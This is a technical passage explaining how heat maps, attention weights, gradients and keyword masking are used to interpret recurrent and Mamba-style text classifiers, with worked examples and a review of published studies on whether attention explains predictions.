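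A map can cover all the coordinates at once by showing the size of the hidden state:

‖h_t‖ = √(Σ_c h_(t,c)²)

where h_(t,c) is coordinate c of the state at position t. In the headline, the sizes are 0.97 for "Football", 1.09 for "profits" and 0.79 for "fall", so "profits" is darkest. Nearly all of its size comes from the second and third coordinates, which have zero weight for Sports. Squaring also removes the sign. A value of −0.9 adds as much to the size as 0.9, although max pooling would discard it as soon as another position had a higher value.

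For a network with max pooling, the map can instead show how many coordinates each position wins:

n_t = number of coordinates c for which h_(t,c) is the largest value in the text

In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) used this count to examine their sentence encoder InferSent, a BiLSTM with 4,096 coordinates, before and after training. In the untrained network, the wins were spread fairly evenly, with somewhat more at the first and last positions. After training, they were concentrated on the words that carry most of the sentence's meaning. A map can therefore have dark patches at both ends before the network has learned anything.

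Sachan and colleagues cite this work for their pooling step, so their colours may be counts of this kind, but they do not confirm it in their paper.

In the headline, "profits" has the largest value in two coordinates, and each of the other words has the largest value in one. These counts don't show how close the values were. In the third coordinate, "profits" has 0.7 and "fall" has 0.6, so the pooled vector would have been almost the same if the value had come from "fall" instead.

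| | "Football" | "profits" | "fall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of hidden state | 0.97 | 1.09 | 0.79 |
| Coordinates won | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Points supplied to Sports | 2.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Points supplied to Business | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |

Both activation measures shade "profits" darkest, although the classifier chose Sports mainly because of the state at "Football". A reader might conclude from the map that the classifier had considered the business context. The measures fail here because they are not specific to a class. The network computes its hidden states before it applies the class weights, so exchanging the two sets of weights would change the output to Business but leave the heat map the same.

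### Attention weights

Classifiers with an attention layer offer another number to colour. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, used additive attention, which passes each hidden state through a small extra layer before comparing it with a learned vector q:

u_t = tanh(W_a h_t + b_a)

W_a and b_a are learned parameters. The weights then come from u_t · q instead of h_t · q, and the pooled vector is still the weighted sum of the hidden states. The model applies attention twice, first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences in the document.

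A position adds α_t (w · h_t) points to the score of a class with weights w, so its contribution depends on the hidden state h_t and the class weights as well as the attention weight α_t. Suppose the headline classifier used attention instead of max pooling, with attention weights of 0.4 for "Football", 0.5 for "profits" and 0.1 for "fall". The three words would add 1.20, 0.35 and 0.07 points to the Sports score, and Sports would still win, by 1.62 to 1.43. "Profits" has the largest attention weight but adds less than a third as much as "Football". Like the activation measures, the attention weights are the same for every class.

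Attention weights respond to context. In Yang and colleagues' restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the weight on "good" ranged from near 0 to near 1. It was mostly low in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, which makes sense because an unhappy customer is likely to write "not good" or to praise only part of the service. But the learned weights added little accuracy. A version that gave equal weight to every word in a sentence and every sentence in a document scored 0.6 to 1.6 points lower on the six datasets. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested more directly whether attention matches importance and found that it often doesn't.

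### Gradients

A gradient map shows how strongly a class score would react to a small change in a word's vector. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, approximate the score S_c of class c by a straight-line function near the actual word vector e:

S_c(e) ≈ w(e) · e + b, where w(e) = ∂S_c/∂e

The absolute value |w(e)| gives one number for each coordinate of the word vector. Li and colleagues drew all 60 numbers as a row of coloured cells. Showing a single shade per word requires combining these numbers, for instance by averaging the absolute values or taking the length of w(e).

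Unlike the earlier measures, this one depends on the class. In the headline example, the gradient of the Sports score with respect to the hidden state is (3, 0, 0, 0) at "Football", all zeros at "profits" and (0, 0, 0, 1) at "fall". The gradient with respect to the word vector of "profits" may still be nonzero, because it includes any effect the word has on the hidden states at neighbouring words.

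Li and colleagues define the gradient for the correct class, which in the headline is Business. Investigating why the classifier chose Sports would require the gradient of the Sports score, or of the difference between the Sports and Business scores. Their description of the results refers to the gradient of the loss rather than of a class score. With the usual loss, −ln p, that gradient combines the scores of all the classes and shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident in the correct one.

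Li and colleagues tried gradient maps on three sentiment classifiers. For "I hate the movie", all three maps highlighted "hate", and the BiLSTM's did so most clearly. They then added "though the plot is interesting" to the sentence. The map for the simplest recurrent network highlighted the added clause and gave almost no colour to "I hate the movie", yet the network correctly labelled the whole sentence very negative. Given the added clause alone, the network confidently labelled it positive, so for the whole sentence it must have relied on the clause that the map barely coloured.

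An important word can have a small gradient because gradients measure only the effect of small changes. Suppose a word raises the input of a tanh function from 0 to 3. The output rises from 0 to 0.995, close to its maximum of 1. The slope there is only about 0.01, so the word's gradient is tiny even though the word produced almost the entire output.

Sensitivity also differs from contribution. At "Football", the gradient of the Sports score with respect to the first coordinate is 3. Multiplying this by the coordinate's value of 0.9 gives its contribution of 2.7 points. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) confirms that this product is the true contribution when a model is linear, but argues against using it for image maps, partly because the input values can dominate the picture.

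Li and colleagues also propose a simpler measure, the squared difference between a word's vector and the average of the sentence's word vectors. It too picks out sentiment words, but it only makes sense if the network learned its word vectors for the task. It uses neither the class nor the recurrent encoder, so it cannot show how the network combined the words.

### A dark position is not always an important word

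Activation and attention maps colour a word by its hidden state, which also depends on other words. Suppose the first coordinate in the headline "Football profits fall" belongs to the backward half of a BiLSTM, which reads "fall", then "profits", then "Football". The value of 0.9 at "Football" could depend heavily on "profits", and might have been 0.3 if the headline had been "Football scores fall". The position contributes 2.7 points, but it isn't clear how many of them come from the word itself.

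Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the hidden states within a text are. Their measure, conicity, takes the cosine between each state and the average state, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and averages the results:

conicity = (1/T) Σ_t cos(h_t, h̄)

where T is the number of positions and h̄ is the average state. Conicity in ordinary LSTMs ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions. States this similar probably contain much of the same information about the surrounding text.

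This may explain why attention maps often colour punctuation. In Mohankumar and colleagues' Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0 percent of the tokens but received 28.6 percent of the attention. On Amazon reviews it made up 10.5 percent and received 34.0 percent. A full stop is little evidence of a review's sentiment, but the state at a full stop can summarise the sentence before it. When the researchers trained LSTMs to make the states within a text differ more, attention largely moved away from punctuation, which supports this explanation. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.5 to 88.5 percent.

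### From numbers to shades

Whoever draws the map must also decide which value gets the darkest shade. This is often the largest value in the text, which can make comparisons between maps misleading. Suppose "profit" in the boot story has a gradient of 0.2 both before and after masking, while "football" has a gradient of 0.8 before masking. "Profit" gets a quarter of the full shade in the first map, but it gets the full shade in the second if its gradient is now the largest. The classifier then appears to rely more on the context, although the gradient for "profit" has not changed.

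*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) shows the same problem in images by drawing one explanation with four different scales. It recommends a common scale for the whole set of pictures, with the darkest shade starting at the set's 99th percentile so that a single extreme value does not make everything else look pale. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also caps values at the 99th percentile and warns that a map without a cap can appear to highlight almost only one pixel. The cap has less effect on a short text, because with seventeen words the 99th percentile within the text is close to the largest value.

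The colours also depend on which value is shown as white. If white stands for zero, the state sizes in the headline give "Football" 90 percent of the full shade and "fall" 72 percent. If white stands for the smallest value in the text, "Football" drops to 63 percent and "fall" has no colour. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) uses a harsher rule for images and gives everything below the 80th percentile the lightest shade. Applied to the boot story, that rule would leave about four of the seventeen words coloured, however evenly the values were spread, so the map would look like evidence of keyword reliance for almost any classifier.

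Thresholds also affect which coordinates a viewer sees. In Strobelt and colleagues' tool, the user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool keeps the coordinates that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. For "a little prince", raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 changed which coordinates remained. The tool can help users guess what a group of coordinates responds to, but the researchers note that it cannot confirm the guess.

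They also advise against using colour hue to show hidden-state values, because people judge position on a graph more accurately. Their tool plots each coordinate as a line.

Attention weights sum to 1, so the average weight depends on the length of the text. It is about 0.059 in a text of seventeen words and 0.007 in one of 140. With a fixed cutoff of 0.05, a word of average weight would be coloured in the short text, but a word in the long text would need seven times the average weight to be coloured.

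Yang and colleagues displayed √p_s × p_w for each word, where p_w is the word's weight and p_s is its sentence's weight. They used the square root because multiplying the two weights directly would have made words in unimportant sentences nearly invisible. For example, if two words each have a weight of 0.5, but one is in a sentence with weight 0.64 and the other is in a sentence with weight 0.04, their products are 0.32 and 0.02, which differ by a factor of sixteen. The displayed values are 0.40 and 0.10, which differ by a factor of four. The square root makes the map easier to read, but the map no longer shows the proportions in which the words enter the document vector.

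A heat map can also hide whether a value is positive or negative. If it shows absolute values, as is common for gradients, a word gets the same shade whether a small increase in its vector's values would raise or lower the Sports score. A scale with two colours preserves the difference. Even when the colours are consistent, two words with the same value may not look equally important. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) studied word length as a source of bias because a longer word has a larger coloured area. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) again found that length and capitalisation changed how important readers thought a word was.

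### Maps for Mamba and xLSTM

Some newer recurrent models have no attention layer, but their equations can still produce attention-like weights. One of them is Mamba, a 2023 design for long sequences. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived such weights from its update rule. For one channel, meaning one coordinate of the layer's input, the rule is

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t, and y_t = C_t h_t

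The layer adjusts A_t, B_t and C_t at each step according to the input. Unlike an LSTM, it doesn't apply tanh to the state between steps, so the output at position i can be written as a weighted sum of the inputs up to that point:

y_i = Σ_(j≤i) α_(i,j) x_j, where α_(i,j) = C_i (A_(j+1) × … × A_i) B_j

Suppose B and C are always 1 and A is always 0.5. The three inputs then have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 in the third output. If the third word lowers A_3 to 0.1, the weights become 0.05, 0.1 and 1, so the layer has discarded most of the first two inputs.

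Unlike ordinary attention weights, these numbers do not go through a softmax, so they can be negative and need not sum to 1. There are also far more of them, because every channel has its own set. A small Mamba model for images has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads, each with one set of weights.

Ali and colleagues average the weights over the channels into one map, add a term for the connections that bypass each layer, and multiply the results across layers. Positive and negative weights can cancel in the average, and the resulting map is the same for every class. A second version uses gradients to produce a map for a chosen class.

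The formula covers only the core of a Mamba layer. The layer also includes a convolution that mixes neighbouring inputs, an activation function, and a gate that multiplies the output. In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024) express these parts as matrices too and multiply all the matrices together. The activation function, SiLU, equals x times sigmoid(x), so they treat sigmoid(x) as a weight that the layer computes from the text. Their maps did better than the earlier version in tests on images and text. They derive similar weights for other recurrent models, including Griffin and RWKV, although for RWKV they leave out one step that mixes neighbouring inputs.

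The weights show how the layer combined its inputs for a given text. They don't show what would happen if a word changed, because changing a word can also change the weights. In upper layers, each input already mixes information from several words, as a hidden state in a BiLSTM does.

*LaTIM* (2025) breaks Mamba's computation into contributions from one token to another, either approximately or exactly, and tests the method on copying, translation and retrieval-based generation. The maps suggest that Mamba struggles to recall details from long texts, perhaps because its focus on relevant tokens is sparse and fades with distance. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares image models, still identifies the activation function, the input-dependent update and the gate as obstacles to explaining Mamba.

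For xLSTM, a family of extended LSTMs, the answer depends on the type of block. *Distil-xLSTM* (2025) describes two. The mLSTM block stores its memory as a matrix and can process positions in parallel. At each step it adds a value vector v_j, stored under a key vector k_j, and later retrieves information with a query vector q_t. Writing out the steps gives v_j a weight proportional to

i_j (f_(j+1) × … × f_t) (k_j · q_t)

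where i and f are the input and forget gates. This closely resembles Mamba's formula, with the forget gates in the role of A. The sLSTM block has a scalar memory and feeds its previous hidden state into the next update, so its steps don't separate in this way.

An ordinary LSTM has the same difficulty. Its memory can be written as a sum with one term per position, but the network computes each term from both the current word and the previous hidden state, so in the boot story the term for "boots" also depends on "football".

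## What changes in a heat map when a keyword is masked?

Suppose a classifier labels the boot maker's profit warning as Sports, and its heat map shows "football" in the darkest shade. After someone masks the word, "profit" and "shares" become darker and the label changes to Business. A reader might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the classifier had relied on "football" and now takes the context into account.

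That conclusion assumes that the spread of colour reflects a change in how the classifier treats the other words, and that the same network produced both pictures. It also assumes that the network handles the placeholder sensibly, and that masking a different word would not have had the same effect. Any of these assumptions can be false, but each can be checked.

### Why the colour spreads

The attention weights in a text sum to 1, so when one word loses weight, the others together must gain the same amount. The table shows this with invented numbers for four words from the boot story. A word's attention score is the value a_t = h_t · q, which the model computes before the softmax turns all the scores into weights.

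| Word | Score before masking | Weight before | Score after masking | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "football", then the placeholder | 3 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.13 |
| "profit" | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.37 |
| "shares" | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.37 |
| "Tuesday" | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.13 |

Masking "football" lowers the sum of the exponentials in the softmax from 26.5 to 7.4, so the weight of every other word becomes 3.6 times as large. The combined weight of the other three words rises from 0.24 to 0.87, although their scores have not changed. All three get darker in the heat map, including "Tuesday", which has nothing to do with business.

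Softmax weights always sum to 1, so an attention map can't turn pale all over. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that a model with softmax attention can't reduce all its weights at once, even when no word deserves much. *What Softmax Throws Away* (Yu and Ha, 2026) describes a related loss of information. If every piece of evidence in a text appears three times instead of once, the weighted average stays the same, because the weights preserve the relative importance of the evidence but not its amount. Similarly, if deleting "football" leaves three words with scores of 1, 1 and 0, the map is the same as it would be for scores of −4, −4 and −5.

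Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, prefer to study attention scores rather than weights. They treat a weight as a word's relative importance within one text and a score as its absolute importance. In their main model, the score comes directly from the word vector, so a word has the same score in every text. Masking "football" in that model would not affect the score of "profit", and any change in the colour of the remaining words would come from the softmax.

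Their analysis of training also suggests that masking a keyword frees more weight than masking an ordinary word, because words strongly associated with a class tend to end up with higher scores than neutral words. This difference in scores depends on a scaling constant in the score formula having a suitable value.

In a bidirectional encoder, masking a keyword can also change the scores of the other words. Each attention weight refers to a word in context, as *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes, so masking "football" changes the hidden states at "boots" and "profit", and possibly their scores.

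Comparing the scores before the softmax separates a real change from the automatic one. A formula in *DeltaTrace* (2026), a paper on explaining language models, splits the change in each weight exactly:

Δα_i = ℓ_i (Δa_i − Δ ln Z), where ℓ_i = Δα_i / Δ ln α_i

Here Δ means the value after masking minus the value before, and Z is the sum of the exponentials. If a weight does not change, ℓ_i is the weight itself. The term with Δa_i comes from the word's own score, and the term with Δ ln Z comes from the change in Z. In the table, the weight of "profit" rises by 0.26, all of it from the change in Z. If masking had also raised the score of "profit" from 1 to 1.5, its weight would have risen by 0.38, 0.12 of it from its own score.

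Scores are only comparable within one network, because separately trained networks can have scores on different scales. Even within one network, adding the same amount to every score does not change the weights, so only the differences between scores matter. We can calculate these differences from the weights alone, since ln(α_i / α_j) = a_i − a_j. Using unrounded weights, "profit" has 2.7 times the weight of "Tuesday" both before and after masking, so the difference between their scores has not changed.

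Max pooling has a similar effect. If the masked word had the largest value in a coordinate, the word with the next-largest value now supplies that coordinate, however small its value is. The BiLSTM that Sachan and colleagues trained has 512 coordinates in each direction, so a map that counts the coordinates each word supplies always has a total of 1,024. If "football" supplied 200 and the placeholder supplies 20, the other words gain 180 even if none of their values has increased. Comparing the values themselves, or the points they add to each class score, avoids this problem. Maps of hidden-state size have no fixed total, so if heat spreads to other words in those maps, the cause is the encoder or the scale used for drawing.

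Other kinds of map can also shift a lot after a trivial change. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, measured a word's importance by how much the model's confidence dropped without it. They removed the least important word from a question, drew a new map, and repeated this until the model's answer was about to change. For the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. Only the least important word had been removed between those steps, and the answer stayed the same. Masking a keyword is therefore not the only change that can cause a large shift in colour.

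### One network or two

A keyword can be masked in the training documents, in the displayed text, in both, or in neither, which gives four combinations of network and text. The table gives an invented probability of the Business label for the boot story in each combination.

| | Shown the plain text | Shown the masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on plain text | A: 0.30 | B: 0.70 |
| Network trained on masked text | C: 0.55 | D: 0.75 |

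A and B differ only in the text, so the rise of 0.40 is the effect of masking on the original network. A and C differ only in training, which adds 0.25 on the plain text. A and D differ in both, by a total of 0.45. If the text is changed first (A to B to D), the text accounts for 0.40 and the training for 0.05. If the training is changed first (A to C to D), the training accounts for 0.25 and the text for 0.20. Comparing A with D alone therefore doesn't show how much each contributed.

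A and B are needed to test whether an existing classifier relies on "football". Supporting the claim that training on masked text makes a network use context better requires A and C.

The 2018 figure shows plain text in its first picture and masked text in its second, so the pair could be A and B or C and D if both pictures come from one network, or A and D if they come from two. The caption describes the effect of masking keywords in one example, which fits A and B. But Sachan and colleagues present the figure as an illustration of their method, which masks keywords in the training data, and that fits A and D. Their accuracy results seem to compare A with C, because anonymization leaves the test documents unchanged. If so, those results don't cover the kind of input shown in the second picture.

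Retraining also changes what an experiment tests. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, masked the words that an explanation method ranked highest, trained a new network on the masked texts, and compared its performance with that of a network trained after random masking. They acknowledge that this tests a type of network on a task rather than any particular trained network. A fault in one classifier might be absent from its retrained version, even if the two have the same design.

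They also found that masking can reveal the label. If "bad" is a strong sign of a negative review and is masked only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains marks a positive one. Similarly, if "football" is masked in Sports stories but not in Business stories, a network trained on the result may learn that "football" means Business. It would then label the boot story correctly by using a new shortcut. Masking the word in every document prevents this. Sachan and colleagues do not specify whether they masked each class's keywords in every document or only in documents of that class.

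### Placeholders that are new to the network

A classifier can only learn how to treat a placeholder if the placeholder occurs in its training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, one replaces it with a placeholder and sees how much the output changes. Since each input is a single word, the masked input is always just the placeholder. The model never had to classify that input in training, so its output depends largely on the random starting values of the parameters and on the training settings. Every importance value is measured against this output and is therefore partly arbitrary.

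Hase and colleagues then tested how much the method of removal matters. They randomly removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words from film reviews and sentence pairs, and compared five ways of removing them in BERT and RoBERTa. On the reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower when the researchers replaced the word vectors with zeros than when they used BERT's own mask placeholder. RoBERTa lost up to 4.7 points more when they deleted words than when they left them in place but blocked attention to them. The same words were missing each time, so these differences come from the method of removal.

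An ordinary recurrent classifier has no mask token like the one BERT learns during pre-training, so masking a keyword usually means deleting it or replacing it with a vector of zeros or an untrained vector.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues trained models on extra copies of each text with most of the words removed and the label unchanged. This raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

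The extra training also changed how important the removed words seemed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the researchers used a random search to find the words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. The average drop was 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 points in models trained on the extra copies. The drop in ordinary models was probably larger partly because the altered text was unfamiliar to them.

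In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) masked words by replacing them with a placeholder for unknown words, starting with the most important, until the label changed. The classifier rated the film-review phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" 99.1 percent positive. With "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" masked, the probability was still 71.7 percent. It then rose again as masking continued, reaching 94.8 percent when only "words", which is not a positive term, was left.

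In tests by Crothers and colleagues, masking words never changed the label for about 35 percent of film reviews, with either BERT or RoBERTa. When the models classified Wikipedia comments as toxic or harmless, the label never changed for 9 percent of comments with BERT and 86 percent with RoBERTa, although the two models were almost equally accurate. Most of these comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment is unlikely to make it toxic. A label that stays the same after masking may therefore be a sign of a sound classifier.

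Crothers and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of masked and unmasked texts. In film reviews averaging about 12 tokens, masking two important tokens moved the representation far outside the range of the training data. Masking two had much less effect in Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97 tokens. This suggests that a placeholder matters more in the seventeen-word boot story than in a scientific abstract. However, these models were transformers. A recurrent encoder might react more or less strongly, because it carries the effect of an unusual vector into the states at neighbouring words.

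A confident "Business" label for the masked boot story is also weak evidence that the classifier found good reasons for it in the remaining words. Feng, Wallace and colleagues cut questions about short passages to 2.3 words on average without changing the model's answer. In one case only the word "did" remained, and the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When they trained the model to be uncertain about such shortened questions, the average length after cutting rose to 5.0 words, and accuracy on full questions stayed about the same.

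Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an explanation faithful only if it meets two conditions. One, validity, is that the model was trained to handle the kind of change used to test the explanation. For masking, this means that the model saw masked text in training. The paper lists zero vectors and random tokens among the common replacements that fail this condition. Their model, Steerling-8B, meets it because it learned by filling in masked words.

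Comparing A with B fails this standard for an ordinary BiLSTM. Comparing C with D comes closer to meeting it, but C and D involve a different network from the one being tested. Developers can avoid this conflict by masking random words during the original training. For a classifier that already exists, it is better to replace "football" with ordinary words that fit the sentence, such as "hiking" or "winter".

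### Repeated draws and random words

Anonymization gives its placeholders random vectors during training, which adds another source of variation. If a masked test document gets random vectors too, the label and the heat map can differ between runs. Suppose the classifier correctly labels the boot story Business in 60 of 100 runs. A researcher who drew only one heat map would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing one with the correct label. Reporting all 100 runs shows how much the result varies and gives an estimate of the true share, about 60 percent with a standard error of 5 points.

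Masking one keyword may also leave others that support the same label. Madsen, Meade and colleagues use the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If "great" is masked, "liked" is still enough for a positive label. An unchanged label therefore doesn't show that the masked word was unimportant, and a corrected label may depend on another keyword, as it could with "galactic" in the 2018 abstract.

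One solution is to recalculate the importance of the remaining words after each round of masking, then mask the words that now rank highest. On hospital records about diabetes, which contain many redundant clues, masking by gradient hurt the classifier's performance more than random masking only with this recalculation. However, each round makes the text less like the training data.

Some labels change no matter what is removed. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, measured how often this happens in classifiers with recurrent encoders and a final attention layer over sentences. They set the weight of the most attended sentence to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, because the document vector would otherwise shrink in a way that never happened in training. They then checked whether the label changed, and repeated the test with a randomly chosen sentence.

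Across four datasets, removing a randomly chosen sentence changed the label in roughly 2 to 5 percent of documents. In another 8 to 12 percent, the label changed only when the most attended sentence was removed. In 84 to 90 percent, neither removal changed the label, perhaps because several sentences supported the same class.

If a study masks keywords only in misclassified documents, accuracy on those documents cannot fall. With four classes, a wrong label that changes at random to another class has a one in three chance of becoming correct. The chance is often higher in practice, since the right class is likely to have the second-highest score. The researcher should therefore also mask keywords in correctly classified documents and count how many become misclassified.

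The most useful comparison is with random words of similar frequency. For each document, the researcher masks the keyword and records the change in output, then restores it and masks the same number of other words. These are chosen at random from words that are about as common in the training data but not on any keyword list. Frequency matters because a word like "the" carries little information about the topic, while training has seldom adjusted the vector of a very rare word. If the comparison words were mostly like "the", almost any content word would look decisive.

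In the boot story, "maker" and "Tuesday" might serve as matched words. A short text contains only a few such words, so the test needs many documents. Suppose that masking the keyword corrects 50 of 200 misclassified stories and masking matched words corrects 16. Only the difference, 34 stories or 17 percent, is evidence that the keywords caused errors. The same comparison applies to the heat map's shading. If masking "Tuesday" spreads the shading about as much as masking "football" does, the spread is not evidence about "football".

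Moon and colleagues' results with random words showed that experiments on training need this control too. A network trained on texts with random words masked would make a useful third row in the table of four combinations.

### Why a changed label is better evidence than a changed colour

The headline "Football profits fall" shows that the label and the heat map's colours need not match. The max-pooling classifier gave Sports 3.1 points and Business 2.3. Suppose that masking "Football" sets its hidden state to zeros and leaves the other two states unchanged. The first pooled coordinate then comes from "profits" and falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Sports drops to 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.0 and Business stays at 2.3, so the label changes to Business.

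Masking "Football" doesn't change the Business score. The classifier uses the business context in the same way both times, and the only difference is that "Football" no longer outweighs it. But on a map of coordinates won, "profits" goes from two to three out of four and gets darker, which wrongly suggests that the classifier has begun to use that context.

Because only the text changes and the network stays the same, the replacement must have caused the change of label. Hase and colleagues object to unfamiliar placeholders, but even they see "no ambiguity" about what lowers a single trained model's confidence in such a test. A change of colour in the heat map is weaker evidence about the network, because the softmax or the pooling step can produce it without any change in how the network treats the other words.

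It can still be unclear whether the effect came from losing the keyword or from adding the placeholder. Trying several replacements helps separate them. Crothers and colleagues show a news story about a recall vote in Venezuela that BERT correctly labelled World. Replacing "vote" with either the placeholder or "election" changed the label to Business. Since "election" is an ordinary word with nearly the same meaning, an odd placeholder can't be the whole explanation, and BERT must have depended on the particular word. The example doesn't show how common such cases are, because "election" was chosen by an adversarial attack, a program that searches for substitutions that cause errors.

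Many labels stayed the same in Serrano and Smith's experiment, which shows that labels are a coarse measure. The difference between two class scores is more informative because it measures an effect even when the label doesn't change.

Class scores can also be used to test the heat map itself. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues' second condition for a faithful explanation is agreement, which means that the explanation's numbers must predict the effect of a change. In the headline, a map of points supplied to Sports gives "Football" 2.7, so masking it should lower the Sports score by 2.7. The score actually drops by 2.1, because "profits" takes over the first coordinate and supplies 0.6 points.

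## Do attention weights show which words decided the prediction?

Suppose a BiLSTM with an attention layer labels the boot story Sports and gives "football" three quarters of the attention. Readers can conclude that "football" decided the label only if a word's attention weight matches its effect on the output. In 2019, Jain and Wallace tested whether it does and concluded that attention weights do not explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* challenged much of their argument the same year. Serrano and Smith ran independent experiments. All three pairs worked mainly with recurrent classifiers.

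### Agreement with other measures of importance

If attention weights show importance, they should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. Their main model was a BiLSTM. For comparison, they trained an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately, so the state at each position contains information about only that word.

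They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. For every pair of words in a text, one checks whether the two measures put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in the opposite order, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.37 means the measures rank 68.5 percent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. The table shows the average tau for five datasets, with a range where the two classes differ.

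| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention and gradients | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Averaging encoder: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SST film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| AG News, World or Business | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
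| Hospital records, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

On the newsgroup posts, the BiLSTM's attention and gradients agreed on little more than half of the pairs. With the averaging encoder, they agreed much more often on every dataset, so the low agreement depends at least partly on the recurrent encoder and is not a general property of attention layers.

Kendall's tau counts every pair of words equally, which is a weakness here. In a review of 179 words, most words have almost no attention weight, and their order may be mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but replied that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention on almost every dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the study convincing.

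Mohankumar and colleagues objected to tau and calculated Pearson correlations instead, which depend mostly on the few words with large values. For ordinary LSTMs, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on the newsgroup posts, but only 0.55 on Yelp and 0.43 on Amazon reviews. These networks were different from those in the table, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that attention and gradients agree better about the darkest words in a heat map than about the rest. Readers notice those darkest words, so tau probably makes attention maps look worse than they are.

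Even perfect agreement between attention and gradients would not prove that a map is faithful, because gradients can miss an important word. Jain and Wallace argue that attention disagrees with more than one reasonable measure of a word's importance, and they do not treat gradients as the truth.

### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace then asked whether the output would change if the attention fell on other words. They kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the weights among the positions 100 times and recorded the median change in the predicted probabilities. In many texts the change was close to zero, even when one word had originally received most of the weight.

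Jain and Wallace also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the model's output within 0.01 of its original value. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. One example is a negative film review that ends by complaining about a waste of time. The BiLSTM gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its attention map highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the probability at 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so explaining the prediction by pointing to the highlighted word is misleading.

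Hospital records were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed the output a lot for patients with diabetes, probably because a few terms in the record identify the disease almost with certainty. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found a more extreme effect. Whenever they altered the attention weights of a network trained on these records, its F1 score fell to 0. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives found, so a score of 0 means the network no longer correctly identified any patient with diabetes. These records average more than 1,800 words, and the task is as close to keyword spotting as any in the dispute. Attention weights may therefore be most informative when a few words in a long document decide the label.

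Wiegreffe and Pinter made two objections to the search for alternative weights. The first is that the network computes attention weights from its hidden states, and training adjusts both together. Jain and Wallace, however, replaced the weights one text at a time, without showing that any trained network would produce the replacements. The map that highlights "was" therefore doesn't describe the behaviour of an actual model.

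Their second objection is that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. The average IMDB review gives the network 179 weights to combine into a single output, so, unsurprisingly, many combinations produce the same number. Jain and Wallace had themselves noted that their search might be finding alternative explanations that are also valid.

This second objection is less helpful to someone diagnosing keyword reliance. The diagnosis is that "football" decided the label and that "profit" and "shares" did not. If the same hidden states give the same output whether the map shades "football" or "shares" darkest, the attention weights are no reason to prefer one account over the other.

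### Does the network need its weights?

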